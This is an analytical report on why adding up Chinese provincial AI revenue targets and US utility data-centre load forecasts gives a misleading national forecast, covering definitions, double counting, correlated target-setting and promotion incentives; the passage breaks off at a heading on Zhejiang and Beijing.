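# Why summed regional AI ambitions mislead forecasts of national AI capacity

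## What regional AI targets measure and what a national forecast needs

Regional and local governments publish many figures about artificial intelligence (AI). A province announces how much revenue its AI firms should earn by 2030, a city announces the size of a new investment fund, and a county announces the computing power of a planned data centre. In the United States, governors announce data-centre projects, and electric utilities forecast how much power those projects will draw. Analysts, journalists and officials add such figures up, or treat one large figure as typical, to estimate how much AI a country will have in a few years. A regional target is a figure that a province, state or city says it will reach by a date. A naive sum is the total of regional figures added without correction. It is usually wrong as a national forecast, for reasons that a forecaster can partly measure.

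In 2025, for example, China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion), according to Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). The "core AI industry" consists of firms whose main business is AI, and official statistics count it separately from the larger "related industries". Zhejiang province's core AI industry was worth 713.1 billion yuan, according to the Hangzhou government's *Zhejiang sets 1.2t yuan AI industry target for 2030* (2026). The Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) put the city's AI industry at an estimated 550 billion yuan or more. In *Guangdong's AI industry exceeds 300 billion yuan, grows over 40 percent*, Li and Zheng (2026) reported an official's figure of over 300 billion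 yuan for Guangdong province. These three regional figures add up to about 1.56 trillion yuan, 30 per cent more than the national figure, without counting the other 28 provinces.

The national figure is no more reliable than the provincial ones. It matches an estimate in CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）*, the AI industry report of a research academy under Li's ministry, which put the core industry at just over 900 billion yuan in 2024. But Ma (2026), in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*, reported that a different institute under the same ministry put the revenue of the "AI core sector" at 2.0 trillion yuan already in 2023. The three provinces' combined total is well below that second figure.

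### What observers add up

Revenue is the most common target in Chinese plans. Zhejiang's government wants its core AI industry to earn 1.2 trillion yuan a year by 2030, about what the ministry says all of China earned in 2025. Fund sizes and spending pledges are the next most common, as in Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong's AI manufacturing plan targets over 20 billion yuan investment by 2027* (2025). Some plans also set targets for computing power. Alyssa Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Guangdong's government wanted more than 40 EFLOPS by 2025 and 60 by 2027, along with an AI industry worth 300 billion yuan by 2025 and 440 billion by 2027. American observers more often include the electricity that planned data centres would draw, measured in megawatts.

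None of these measures converts neatly into another. Revenue is an annual amount, whereas a fund's size is a total that managers may spend over a decade or more. A computing figure is the peak speed of a set of machines, and a megawatt figure includes power for cooling and other equipment in the building.

One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, or 1,000 PFLOPS. Chinese plans often shorten PFLOPS to "P". China Daily (2026) put China's total "intelligent computing", the official term for computing power from AI chips, at 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025. Computing power can also be expressed in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a widely used AI processor, that would match it. One H100 performs roughly one PFLOPS at the reduced numerical precision common in AI work, so an EFLOPS is about 1,000 H100-equivalents. Chips do more calculations per second at lower precision,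 so two EFLOPS figures are comparable only if both assume the same precision.

Guangdong reported that it reached its 2025 revenue target. The same government set the target and supplied the result, so its report is weak evidence about the industry's true size.

### National AI capacity

National AI capacity means what a country can do with AI at a given date. Forecasters can measure it by usable computing power, spending, firms and people, or models produced, and the answer depends on which they choose. Beijing, Zhejiang and Shanghai could each cite a figure to claim the lead among China's regions. The Beijing government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) reports that the capital had more than 2,400 AI firms and a core industry of nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024. Zhejiang has fewer core firms (2,065) but reported about twice that revenue a year later. China Daily's *Shanghai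 rising as leader in AI integration* (2026) reports that Shanghai has nearly 300,000 AI professionals, roughly a third of the national pool, while Beijing's government says the capital has more than 40 per cent of the country's top talent.

Revenue can mislead at the national level too. CAICT counted more than 6,600 Chinese AI companies in June 2026, 15 per cent of the world total, and attributed 55 per cent of the industry to applications, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). Strong sales of AI applications could therefore fulfil a revenue forecast in a country that trains few advanced models. Forecasting how many large models Chinese firms could train in 2028 requires an estimate of their working chips, for which industry revenue is at best a loose proxy.

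A usable forecast has to specify its measure and date, count each chip, firm or yuan once, and show how far along the counted projects are.

### Announced, funded, built, in use

A project's stage is how far it has progressed. A hypothetical county might announce a computing centre of 1,000 PFLOPS, about 1,000 H100-equivalents, for 300 million yuan. That price is realistic. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips* describes a Hubei company that filed plans for 128 servers of H200 chips, the H100's successor, at 307 million yuan.

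At the announced stage, the centre consists of a press release and a line in the county's plan for 1,000 PFLOPS. A bank and a city fund then commit 180 million yuan, enough to fund 600 PFLOPS. Suppliers deliver chips for only 400 PFLOPS, and engineers switch them on, so the built capacity is 400 PFLOPS. Customers rent enough time to keep those chips busy for a quarter of the year. The centre's utilisation, the share of installed computing power doing useful work over a period, is therefore 25%. That is equivalent to 100 PFLOPS in use, while the county's plan still lists 1,000.

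The completion rate is the share of projects at one stage that reach a later stage by a given date. Measured rates are hard to find, but some reported figures help. Wang writes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that Chinese developers and local governments proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, that over 100 have since fallen through, and that many finished centres stood idle or ran at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. Some of the remaining projects may still exist only on paper, so the first two figures do not show that four in five projects succeed.

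### Who sets the figures in China

China's central government sets policy direction through five-year plans. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), found 52 mentions of AI in the fifteenth plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, up from six in the previous plan.

The more specific national goals are in the "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued in August 2025. It covers AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Under the plan, new-generation smart devices (such as phones, cars and robots) and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) should reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society". The plan does not define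 penetration or set targets in yuan or for computing power.

The State Council's earlier AI plan, from 2017, did set targets in yuan. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, lists them as 150 billion yuan for the core industry by 2020 and 400 billion by 2025. The ministry's figure for 2025 is three times that 2025 target. Either the industry outgrew the plan or statisticians now count more firms as core, and we can't tell which from the totals alone.

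The State Council addressed AI Plus to the governments of all provinces, autonomous regions and province-level cities, and told them to adapt it to local conditions under the coordination of the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency. The provinces then added targets in yuan. Jiangsu's government copied the six fields and the 90 per cent goal and added a target of more than 1 trillion yuan for its AI industry by 2030 (China Daily, 2026). The Chongqing government's *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the AI plan of a large inland city with provincial rank, also has the 90 per cent goal and adds a target of 250 billion yuan. AI Plus has no yuan target, so the sum of these 2030 targets cannot be checked against it. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the Berlin think tank MERICS, treats the national percentages as signals to officials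 and firms about where to direct their efforts, and looks to provincial and sectoral plans for the detail.

All 31 of China's provincial-level governments now have their own five-year outlines. According to People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026), the outlines together contain the phrase "artificial intelligence" more than 1,400 times, and 23 include plans to expand or improve computing infrastructure. In the same article, a planning agency official warned the provinces against "blind expansion".

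Provinces contain cities, which contain counties. Chongqing's government sent its plan to every district and county under it. Counties also buy hardware. Reuters found a firm owned by Binhai county, in Jiangsu, seeking 384 H200 chips. A project like that can appear in the figures of the county, the city and the province. Not all AI policy starts in Beijing. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, notes that the cities of Hangzhou and Hefei had AI policies before the 2017 national plan. It also notes that local governments' share of public spending on science and technology rose from 48 per cent in 2007–2011 to 59 per cent in 2015–2016.

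### Who sets the figures in the United States

American states have no equivalent of AI Plus to copy. Governors court data-centre developers and propose AI programmes, and legislatures approve the funding, tax exemptions and rules. But the figures people add up mostly come from electricity companies. Each utility collects connection requests from customers in its territory and forecasts its load, or demand for power. Many publish these forecasts in long-range resource plans. RMI's *Get a Load of This* (2025) pooled 121 such plans, covering 48 per cent of US electricity sales, and found expected load growth of 20 per cent from 2023 to 2035. Regional grid operators, which run the high-voltage network across one or more states, also make forecasts.

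An American regional total is typically a sum of forecasts based on customers' requests for power. It reflects political promises less than a Chinese target does, but it has its own problems. American Electric Power, a utility with customers in 11 states, had 190 gigawatts (GW) of requests in its queue but financial commitments from customers for only 24 GW, S&P Global reported. ESIG (2025), an association of power-system engineers, reviewed more than two dozen forecasts of large loads and found that the methods "lack transparency and consistency". David Rosner, as chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national regulator, wrote to six grid operators to ask how they verify that a prospective customer will ever start operating and how they prevent the same request from being counted twice.

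### From a regional figure to a claim about a country

In 2019 Gregory Allen, then at the Center for a New American Security, said the US government was "at risk of being outspent by a provincial government of China". He pointed to a Shanghai programme of "$15 billion over 10 years" and to the $2 billion over five years that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was putting into AI. Averaged over ten years, the Shanghai programme would come to $1.5 billion a year. That is still more than the US federal estimate for non-defence AI research in fiscal 2020, which comes to about $0.97 billion in the figures cited in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

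A regional AI funding target may not count the same kind of money as a national spending figure. Colvin and colleagues examined a comparison between US federal research spending and a $15 billion AI fund announced by Tianjin's city government. The Tianjin sum did not appear to be annual, specific to research, provided by the central government, or actually spent. Across all the Chinese programmes they studied, they found $138 million in 2018 that might fairly be compared with the US figure. That is a deliberate lower bound from a narrow set of programmes, not an estimate of China's total. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese public spending on AI research in 2018 was of the same order of magnitude as planned US spending for 2020.

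Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, added up the load forecasts that 66 US utilities and other planning bodies file with FERC. The total was 166 GW of growth in national peak demand over five years, about 90 GW of it from data centres. They compared the data-centre figure with market analysts' estimates of about 65 GW, including one based on expected chip shipments, and concluded that the utilities' figure was probably about 25 GW too high. They also point out that no public utility forecast separates AI from other data-centre load. Even an accurate total would therefore include more than AI.

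### Five ways the total goes wrong

Most of the errors make the sum too high. It can also be too low, because private firms build capacity that appears in no regional plan and some regions publish no figure.

1. Regions set high targets together. When the centre names a priority, officials everywhere have the same reason to promise a lot, and local targets for 2020 came to 429 billion yuan against the national 150 billion, by Nesta's count. Independent errors would partly cancel in a sum, but errors with a common cause do not: if every province overshoots by half, so does the total.

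2. The figures do not add up even when each is accurate. Provinces draw the line around the core AI industry differently, and a firm with offices in several provinces may count in each of them. The second fault is double counting, which also affects funds, projects and chips.

3. Governments announce money that nobody spends. Much of it sits in guidance funds, Chinese investment funds that a government body sets up with a fundraising target, most of which outside investors are meant to supply. The paid-in capital, the money that investors have actually handed over, can be far below the target.

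4. Computing power goes unused. A centre may open with fewer chips than planned, or open in full and find few customers.

5. Regions count on the same shared inputs, such as advanced chips, whose national supply is limited. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, drawing on a Bloomberg analysis from July 2025, describes plans for new centres, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, that would need more than 115,000 chips under US export restrictions. Officials put the number of such chips in all of China nearer 25,000. Any one of those centres might have found its chips, but on that estimate they could not all have done so. The ceiling moves with export rules and domestic production, so a forecaster has to estimate it for the forecast date.

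## Why provinces set high targets at the same time

Chinese provinces do not choose their AI targets independently. The central government names a priority, provincial governments repeat it in their plans, and cities and counties then write their own plans, often with a higher figure at each step.

In July 2017 the State Council issued its national AI plan, and the industry ministry followed with a three-year action plan for 2018 to 2020. Jiangsu province's first AI plan, the Jiangsu Economic and Information Technology Commission's *江苏省新一代人工智能产业发展实施意见* (2018), cites both documents in its opening lines as the reason it was written. The commission wanted Jiangsu to build a first-mover advantage, and it told city and county offices to carry out the plan in light of local conditions.

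Provincial officials also watched other provinces. *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, compares the State Council's plan with the provincial ones. Jiangxi published the first provincial plan about six weeks after the State Council's. Anhui's officials justified theirs partly by pointing out that other provinces already had one. The State Council's plan refers to international competition and national competitiveness 14 times, compared with 11 times in all the provincial plans combined. Provincial officials wrote about AI mainly as a source of local growth and as a contest between regions.

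### The margin at each level

AI targets are too recent and patchy to measure how much each level of government adds, but growth targets for gross domestic product (GDP) go back decades. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) collected them from five-year plans and annual government reports between 1986 and 2016 in *Target Setting in Tournaments*. In the three five-year plans from 2001 to 2015, every province set a growth target above the national one. The table gives average annual targets in per cent. The provincial and city columns leave out Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing, cities that rank as provinces.

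| Year | National target | Average of provinces | Average of cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| 2008 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| 2012 | 7.5 | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| 2015 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.7 |

In 2012 the national target was 7.5 per cent, while the average city's target was 13.3 per cent. Li and colleagues also had county targets for three provinces (Shanxi, Fujian and Gansu), where counties set even higher targets than cities.

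Provincial growth targets exceed the national target by more when the central government puts more emphasis on growth. In 1992 Deng Xiaoping, then China's de facto leader, toured the south to press for market reforms, and the central government then raised its growth target from 6 to 8.5 per cent. The provinces raised theirs by more, from an average of 6.8 to 10.4 per cent. In 2014 Xi Jinping announced a "New Normal" of slower growth, in which GDP would count for less when the Communist Party judged local officials. The average provincial margin over the national target fell from 3.6 percentage points in 2012 to 1.1 points in 2016.

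### Promotion as a contest

Growth targets have not been binding since China began its market reforms in 1978, but officials still take them seriously. Li and colleagues attribute this to competition for promotion. Provincial leaders compete for a few posts at the centre, city leaders compete for posts in their province, and growth improves their chances. In the paper's model, the higher a superior's target, the more an extra point of growth helps a subordinate's career.

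The model is a Tullock contest, in which each contestant's chance of winning is his or her score divided by the sum of everyone's scores. Suppose k officials compete for one promotion worth V, and an effort of x reduces each official's payoff by ½cx². If all try equally hard, each wins with probability 1/k and can expect a net gain of V/k − ½cx². The superior wants as much effort as possible, but some officials would give up if this gain fell below zero, so the most effort the superior can get is given by x² = 2V/(kc). Getting that much effort requires the score to have an elasticity of 2k/(k − 1) with respect to growth, meaning that one per cent more growth raises an official's score by that many per cent.

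The formula gives an elasticity of 2.07 for 31 provinces, 2.22 for ten cities in a province, and 2.29 for eight counties in a city. A higher elasticity requires a higher target, so targets rise from provinces to cities to counties as the number of rivals falls. With fewer rivals, each official has a better chance of winning and will accept a more demanding contest. The formula does not depend on the value of the promotion or the cost of effort.

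This explains why targets rise down the hierarchy but not much about how far they rise. The evidence is reasonable but not decisive. Li and colleagues studied promotions of city party secretaries and mayors in 517 annual provincial contests from 2003 to 2014. They found that growth helped officials win promotion, although the effect was statistically significant only after they accounted for the officials' age, education and time in office. They also tested whether provinces with more competing cities set lower targets. Each additional economically important city was associated with a five-year target 0.13 percentage points lower. When they counted all cities, including small ones whose leaders have little chance of promotion, the effect was smaller and not significant.

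They also tested two rival explanations. If provinces set high targets to win money from the centre, higher targets should go with larger transfers, but they did not. If officials set high targets to show loyalty, they should be promoted more often, but they were not. A simpler motive may still play a part. A column in the Shanghai Municipal Information Office's *What can we learn from China's provincial-level GDP targets?* (2026) describes the view that aiming high protects local governments, since a province that misses its own target but grows faster than the country has not failed badly.

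All of these tests concern GDP, so applying the model to AI is an inference, though a plausible one because officials compete for the same posts whatever the centre's priority. The model also suggests a large margin when the centre stresses a goal and a small one when it does not, and since 2017 the centre has stressed AI more and GDP less.

### Growth targets in 2026

The gap between provincial and national GDP growth targets has almost closed. In March 2026 Premier Li Qiang set a national target of 4.5 to 5 per cent (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China targets 4.5-5% GDP growth*, 2026). The provinces' targets average 5.04 per cent, down from 5.24 per cent in 2025 (Chen and Zhang, *China's 31 Provinces Set Development Targets for 2026*, 2026). Xizang (Tibet) has the highest, at above 7 per cent. Weighted by the size of each province's economy, the average is 5.0 per cent.

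The column from the Shanghai Municipal Information Office, published three days before the national target, used the provincial targets to predict it. Over the previous decade the weighted provincial average had exceeded the national target by 0.67 points a year, but in 2025 the gap was only 0.25 points. The columnist used the recent gaps to forecast a national target between 4.5 and 4.75 per cent. Subtracting the 2025 gap from the latest weighted provincial average gives 4.75 per cent, the middle of the range that Li announced, while subtracting the ten-year average gap gives 4.33 per cent, below that range. Forecasters can correct regional targets for a known margin, but an old margin can give the wrong answer even for GDP, which has decades of records.

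The column forecast a target, but forecasters usually want to predict the outcome. Sixteen of the 31 provinces missed their growth targets in 2025. Over about a decade, Zhejiang met its target 82 per cent of the time, while Heilongjiang did so once in eleven attempts. Richer provinces generally did better. The margin between provincial and national targets was less of a problem when the economy grew faster. From 1997 to 2014, in the data of Li and colleagues, provincial targets averaged 9.9 per cent, well above the national target, but reported growth was higher still, averaging 11.2 per cent.

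### The first round of AI targets

By the end of 2018, more than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 policies to support AI. Nesta added up the 2020 targets in the plans that gave a figure and got 429 billion yuan, nearly three times the State Council's target of 150 billion. Nesta warned that the totals were hard to interpret because the line between core AI and related industries was unclear, but it took the ratio as a measure of local ambition.

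Khanal and colleagues later added up the targets of 13 provinces and got 432 billion yuan, about half of it from Beijing (112 billion) and Shanghai (100 billion). Beijing, Zhejiang, Chongqing and Hubei had set targets for other years, so Khanal and colleagues used growth rates to estimate the 2020 equivalents. Shanghai's target covered an "important AI industry", which may not match the core industry elsewhere. The other eight provinces' targets add up to 142 billion yuan, so Guangdong, Sichuan and six provinces with small AI industries together promised almost as much as the State Council wanted from the whole country.

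Eight provinces' 2025 targets for the AI industry add up to 704 billion yuan, against a national target of 400 billion. That sum leaves out Shanghai, whose government planned an AI industry of 400 billion yuan by 2025, equal to the national target, Global Times reported. In the broader category of AI-related industries, the provinces' 2025 targets add up to 4.67 trillion yuan, slightly less than the national target of 5 trillion. Many provinces are missing from that sum too, so it is weak evidence that the provinces aimed lower.

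Local governments did the same with big data, an earlier priority. According to a finance ministry report covered by DatacenterDynamics, local revenue targets for big-data industries totalled three times the central government's target for the same year. Meanwhile, many data centres in smaller cities were running at half capacity.

The AI and big-data targets exceeded the national ones by almost 200 per cent, a far larger margin than for GDP. In the plans for 2006 to 2010, the average province aimed for GDP growth of 10.15 per cent a year and the central government for 7.5 per cent, a difference that compounds to an economy about 13 per cent larger after five years. One likely reason for the larger AI margin is that AI was a small industry with no settled definition, so a province could promise a large multiple of a small number and later decide which firms to count.

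### What 2020 brought

It is hard to say whether the provinces hit their 2020 targets. Xinhua (2021) reported CAICT's estimate that the AI industry was worth 303 billion yuan in 2020. Synced's *Shenzhen AI Industry Association White Paper* (2021) describes the association's estimate of 325 billion yuan for the "key AI industry". Both figures are about twice the national target and well below the provincial sum.

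Other estimates are much lower. A vice minister of industry said China's core AI industry was worth only 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to China Daily's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). The Internet Society of China forecast an AI market of 71 billion yuan for 2020, according to China Daily's *China's AI market to reach 71b yuan in 2020* (2019). The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur expected $6.27 billion, about 43 billion yuan, according to China Services Info's *China to become major impetus to global AI market growth*. iiMedia Research, a Chinese consultancy, gives 150 billion yuan for 2020 and forecasts 400 billion for 2025, but it probably copied these figures from the State Council's targets, which are identical.

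The provincial sum was about 42 per cent higher than CAICT's figure and the national target about 50 per cent lower, so the sum was the better forecast by that measure. Against the Internet Society's or IDC's figure, the provincial sum was six to ten times too high.

Later figures make the provincial targets look better still. China Banking News reported that CAICT estimated the core industry at 508 billion yuan in 2022, up 18 per cent. That implies about 430 billion in 2021, so by CAICT's count the industry reached the total the provinces had targeted for 2020 a year late. The ministry's figure of 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025 is also well above the 704 billion that eight provinces had promised.

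A changing definition could account for much of this. The minister of industry said in June 2022 that the core industry had passed 400 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). That is almost eight times the ministry's figure of 51 billion for the end of 2019, two and a half years earlier. But CAICT's growth rate for 2020 implies that the industry was worth about 263 billion in 2019, five times the figure from its parent ministry. At least some of the ministry's growth therefore probably came from counting more firms. The 2020 round is good evidence that provinces together aim far above the national target, but it can't reliably show how far they overshoot the industry's actual size, because estimates of that size differ so much.

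### The 2026 plans and the warnings from Beijing

By 2025 the central government was publicly worried about provinces crowding into the same industries. At a meeting on urban development in July, Xi Jinping complained that new projects always involved AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). The Party journal Qiushi (2026) published a speech from the meeting in which Xi told cities to build on their own resources and avoid "homogeneous competition".

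In August 2025, days after the State Council released the AI Plus plan, Zhang Kailin of the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, warned regions at a press conference against "disorderly competition and blind expansion". But Nurmamat reported in *China doubles down on AI* that, at the same press conference, the commission also promised vouchers to help companies pay for computing power and new subsidies for consumers who buy AI products.

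The provinces' five-year outlines for 2026 to 2030 came out after these warnings. All 31 mention both AI and computing power, and 30 mention large models, according to Xinhua's *解码省级“十五五”规划纲要丨差异化布局 AI发展“一盘棋”初具雏形* (2026). Fewer mention industries that are harder to enter, with 25 naming semiconductors, 23 chips and 21 integrated circuits. People's Daily counted 27 provinces planning high-quality datasets, 17 working on models and algorithms, and 18 with plans for all six fields of AI Plus.

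Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, still had no AI plan based on the State Council's 2017 plan in May 2023, according to Khanal and colleagues. Its new outline mentions computing power 40 times, more than any other province's. The outline of Guangxi, a poorer region bordering Vietnam, mentions AI 188 times.

An outline may mention AI many times without setting a firm target. The counts still show that Xi's remark did not persuade any province to leave out AI or computing power. They also show that provinces are choosing their priorities from the same list, so their forecasting errors will be similar.

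### Why the errors do not cancel

How much of the error cancels in a sum depends on how closely the provinces' errors are linked.

Suppose 31 provinces of equal size each set a target with a random error of 30 per cent (one standard deviation). If the errors are independent, the typical error of the total is 30 per cent divided by the square root of 31, or about 5 per cent. If each pair of provinces has errors with a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the total is

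30% × √(0.5 + 0.5/31) ≈ 22%.

Adding more provinces would barely reduce the error. Only the second term under the root shrinks as their number grows, so the error would stay above 21 per cent even with thousands of provinces.

A bias that all provinces share does not shrink when their targets are added together. If each province sets its target 40 per cent above what it expects, a forecaster who assumed independent errors would report the total as accurate to within about 5 per cent, when it would be 40 per cent too high.

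Provinces' targets also differ greatly in size. In the 2020 targets that Khanal and colleagues collected, Beijing and Shanghai made up about half of the total. With 13 provinces of those sizes, independent errors of 30 per cent in each target would leave the total off by about 12 per cent, the same as with six equal provinces. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the total would be off by 23 per cent, only slightly more than with 31 equal provinces. When errors are correlated, the number and size of the provinces matter much less than the causes the errors share.

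Nobody knows the real correlation for AI targets, and 0.5 is only an illustration. Estimating it would take several rounds of targets and outcomes measured under the same definition, but China has had only one or two rounds, and the definition has been changing. Provincial growth targets suggest that the correlation isn't small, since in 2012 every province set its target above the national one.

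### Targets that change the outcome

A target is also an instruction, so it can help bring about the result it sets. Li and colleagues found that when a province set its annual growth target one point higher, its growth was about half a point higher, controlling for national conditions, the province's usual growth and its growth the year before. Officials may raise their targets when they already expect a good year, which would produce the same pattern without any extra effort. The link also held when Li and colleagues used electricity consumption instead of GDP, which local officials have reason to exaggerate.

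Trying to meet targets can add to local debt. The Shanghai column cites research on Chinese cities which found that when growth fell one percentage point short of target, the local government's debt rose by 0.76 per cent of GDP. A local government short of its AI target could similarly borrow to build a computing centre, which would raise the construction figures whether or not anyone needed the centre. A forecaster who treats targets as self-fulfilling therefore has to consider which measures they raise, because local spending increases revenue and construction more readily than the number of good models.

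Chinese officials also argue that provinces no longer copy one another. In People's Daily Online's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026), Xiao Hongwei, a researcher at a centre under the planning agency, described regions as using their own strengths in complementary ways. Anhui makes memory chips, Hubei specialises in optical communications, and Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Guizhou host computing centres that run on their clean energy. The argument has some merit. Anhui's speciality goes beyond planning, since two of its chipmakers, Nexchip and ChangXin, listed their shares in Hong Kong and mainland China in July 2026. But there is less division of labour among the leading regions, as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong all aim for global competitiveness in AI in their new five-year plans.

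Specialisation should reduce some errors, because provinces that do different things are less likely to claim the same customers. It does less to reduce the correlation between provinces' errors. Hubei's optical firms sell to data centres, Anhui's memory makers supply the servers inside them, and Guizhou rents the servers out. If Chinese companies buy less AI computing than these provinces expect, all three will miss their targets in the same year.

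## Why provincial AI industry figures do not add up to the national one

Even if every province hit its AI target exactly, the sum of the targets would overstate the national industry. Differing definitions and double counting already affect the 2025 figures, before any promised growth is added. Forecasters therefore have to separate errors in the size a province reports from errors in the growth it promises.

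### The national figures

The ministry's figure of 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025 began as a CAICT prediction in January 2026. Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) then reported a lower figure from a ministry conference, over 1 trillion yuan. In March, according to Xinhua, the minister gave the 1.2 trillion figure and said there were more than 6,200 AI companies. In August, CAICT estimated that the industry had grown by 40 per cent.

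These figures are all loose minimums. Growth of 40 per cent on CAICT's 900 billion for 2024 gives 1.26 trillion. The 200 billion gap between "over 1 trillion" and "over 1.2 trillion" is almost as large as Guangdong's whole core AI industry in 2024, which Zhuang (2025), in *The scale of Guangdong's core AI industry exceeds 220 billion yuan*, put at just over 220 billion.

Xinhua reported that CAICT's breakdown of the 2025 total has 55 per cent for applications, 38 per cent for a "foundational" segment and 7 per cent for models and frameworks. On a total of 1.2 trillion yuan, those shares come to 660 billion for applications, 456 billion for the foundational segment and 84 billion for models and frameworks.

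The national goal for 2030 covers more than the core AI industry. Zheng Shanjie, head of the National Development and Reform Commission, said in March 2026 that "AI-related industries" would exceed 10 trillion yuan by the end of the decade, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). The State Council set the same figure in its 2017 plan, along with 1 trillion yuan for the core industry. The core industry passed its 2030 target in 2025, but the related-industry target has not changed.

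At the same press conference, Zheng announced another goal of 10 trillion yuan for 2030, for six "emerging pillar industries". Xinhua's *China's emerging pillar industries to surpass 10t yuan in 2030* (2026) lists integrated circuits and intelligent robots among them. A company that makes AI chips could count towards both goals, so the two cannot be added together.

### What the provinces report

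Zhejiang's figures for 2025 and 2030 come from a provincial briefing that the Hangzhou government reported, and its 2027 target comes from Jiemian's *Zhejiang targets 1 trillion yuan in AI industry revenue by 2027*. Beijing's 2025 figure of 450 billion yuan is the city planning commission's estimate, cited by Wang (2026), a reporter at China City News. In January 2026 the city adopted an action plan to pass 1 trillion yuan within two years, and the table lists this target under 2027. Guangdong's 2025 figure comes from Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong hosts first AI application matchmaking conference in Shenzhen* (2026), and Chen reported its 2027 target in 2024.

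Other provinces give a target but no starting point. Huanqiu's *江苏提出目标:2027年人工智能产业规模迈过万亿元大关* (2026) reports that Jiangsu wants its AI industry to pass 1 trillion yuan by 2027, although China Daily gave the date as 2030. The Hong Kong news agency ET Net covered Shandong's plan, and Taibo Network's *Liaoning* (2025) reproduces Liaoning's. The Hubei Provincial Government's *Hubei Province releases Implementation Opinions on Accelerating the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out Hubei's target.

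The table is in billions of yuan. A dash marks a figure that these sources do not give.

| Province | 2025 reported | 2027 target | 2030 target | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang | 713.1 | over 1,000 | over 1,200 | Core industry, revenue; targets cover larger firms |
| Shanghai | over 550 | — | — | "AI industry", estimate |
| Beijing | about 450 | over 1,000 | — | Core industry, "scale" |
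| Guangdong | over 300 | 440 | — | Core industry, output value |
| Jiangsu | — | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | "AI industry", "scale" |
| Hubei | — | 350 | — | "AI industry", "scale" |
| Shandong | — | over 200 | — | Core industry, "scale" |
| Liaoning | — | 100 | — | Core industry, "scale" |
| Chongqing | — | — | over 250 | "Intelligent economy core industry", "scale" |

"Scale" translates *guimo*, a word that Chinese officials use for revenue, output or an estimate of either. The figures also depend on whether they cover the core AI industry or related industries. Shandong's government wants a core industry of over 200 billion yuan by 2027 and "related industries" of over 1 trillion. Comparing Shandong's larger figure with Guangdong's core figure would make Shandong's industry look more than twice the size of Guangdong's.

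Anhui is missing because its January 2026 plan uses a different measure, the number of AI applications in use. According to China Electronics News (2026), the provincial government wants more than 5,000 by 2027 and more than 10,000 by 2030.

The seven targets for 2027 add up to 4.09 trillion yuan. The national core industry would have to grow by 85 per cent a year to reach that total from 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, and the total leaves out Shanghai and 23 other provinces.

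### The excess in the 2025 figures

Most of that implausible total reflects reported revenue rather than ambition. Zhejiang's reported revenue for 2025 equals 59 per cent of the national figure and exceeds CAICT's estimate for AI applications in the whole country. Shanghai's figure equals 46 per cent of the national total, Beijing's 38 per cent and Guangdong's 25 per cent. Together, the four figures add up to 2.01 trillion yuan, or 168 per cent of the national total.

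By CAICT's count, Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Shandong held more than 80 per cent of the national AI industry in 2025, or between 0.96 and 1.2 trillion yuan. The five provinces' own figures add up to 2.13 trillion, between 1.8 and 2.2 times as much. That total includes about 118 billion for Shandong, inferred from its target of growing 30 per cent a year to reach 200 billion in 2027.

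Firm counts have the same problem. Beijing reports over 2,500 AI firms, Guangdong over 2,000 and Zhejiang 2,065, at least 6,565 in all. CAICT counted just over 6,600 nationwide in June 2026, which would leave almost none for the rest of the country, including Shanghai and Jiangsu.

Officials do not seem to check their claims against the national total. The Beijing government said its 350 billion yuan in 2024 was half of the country's core AI industry, but it was 39 per cent of CAICT's total. The planning commission again claimed about half for 2025, but Beijing's figure was 450 billion yuan, and half of the 1.2 trillion yuan national industry would be 600 billion.

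### Promised growth in Zhejiang and Beijing

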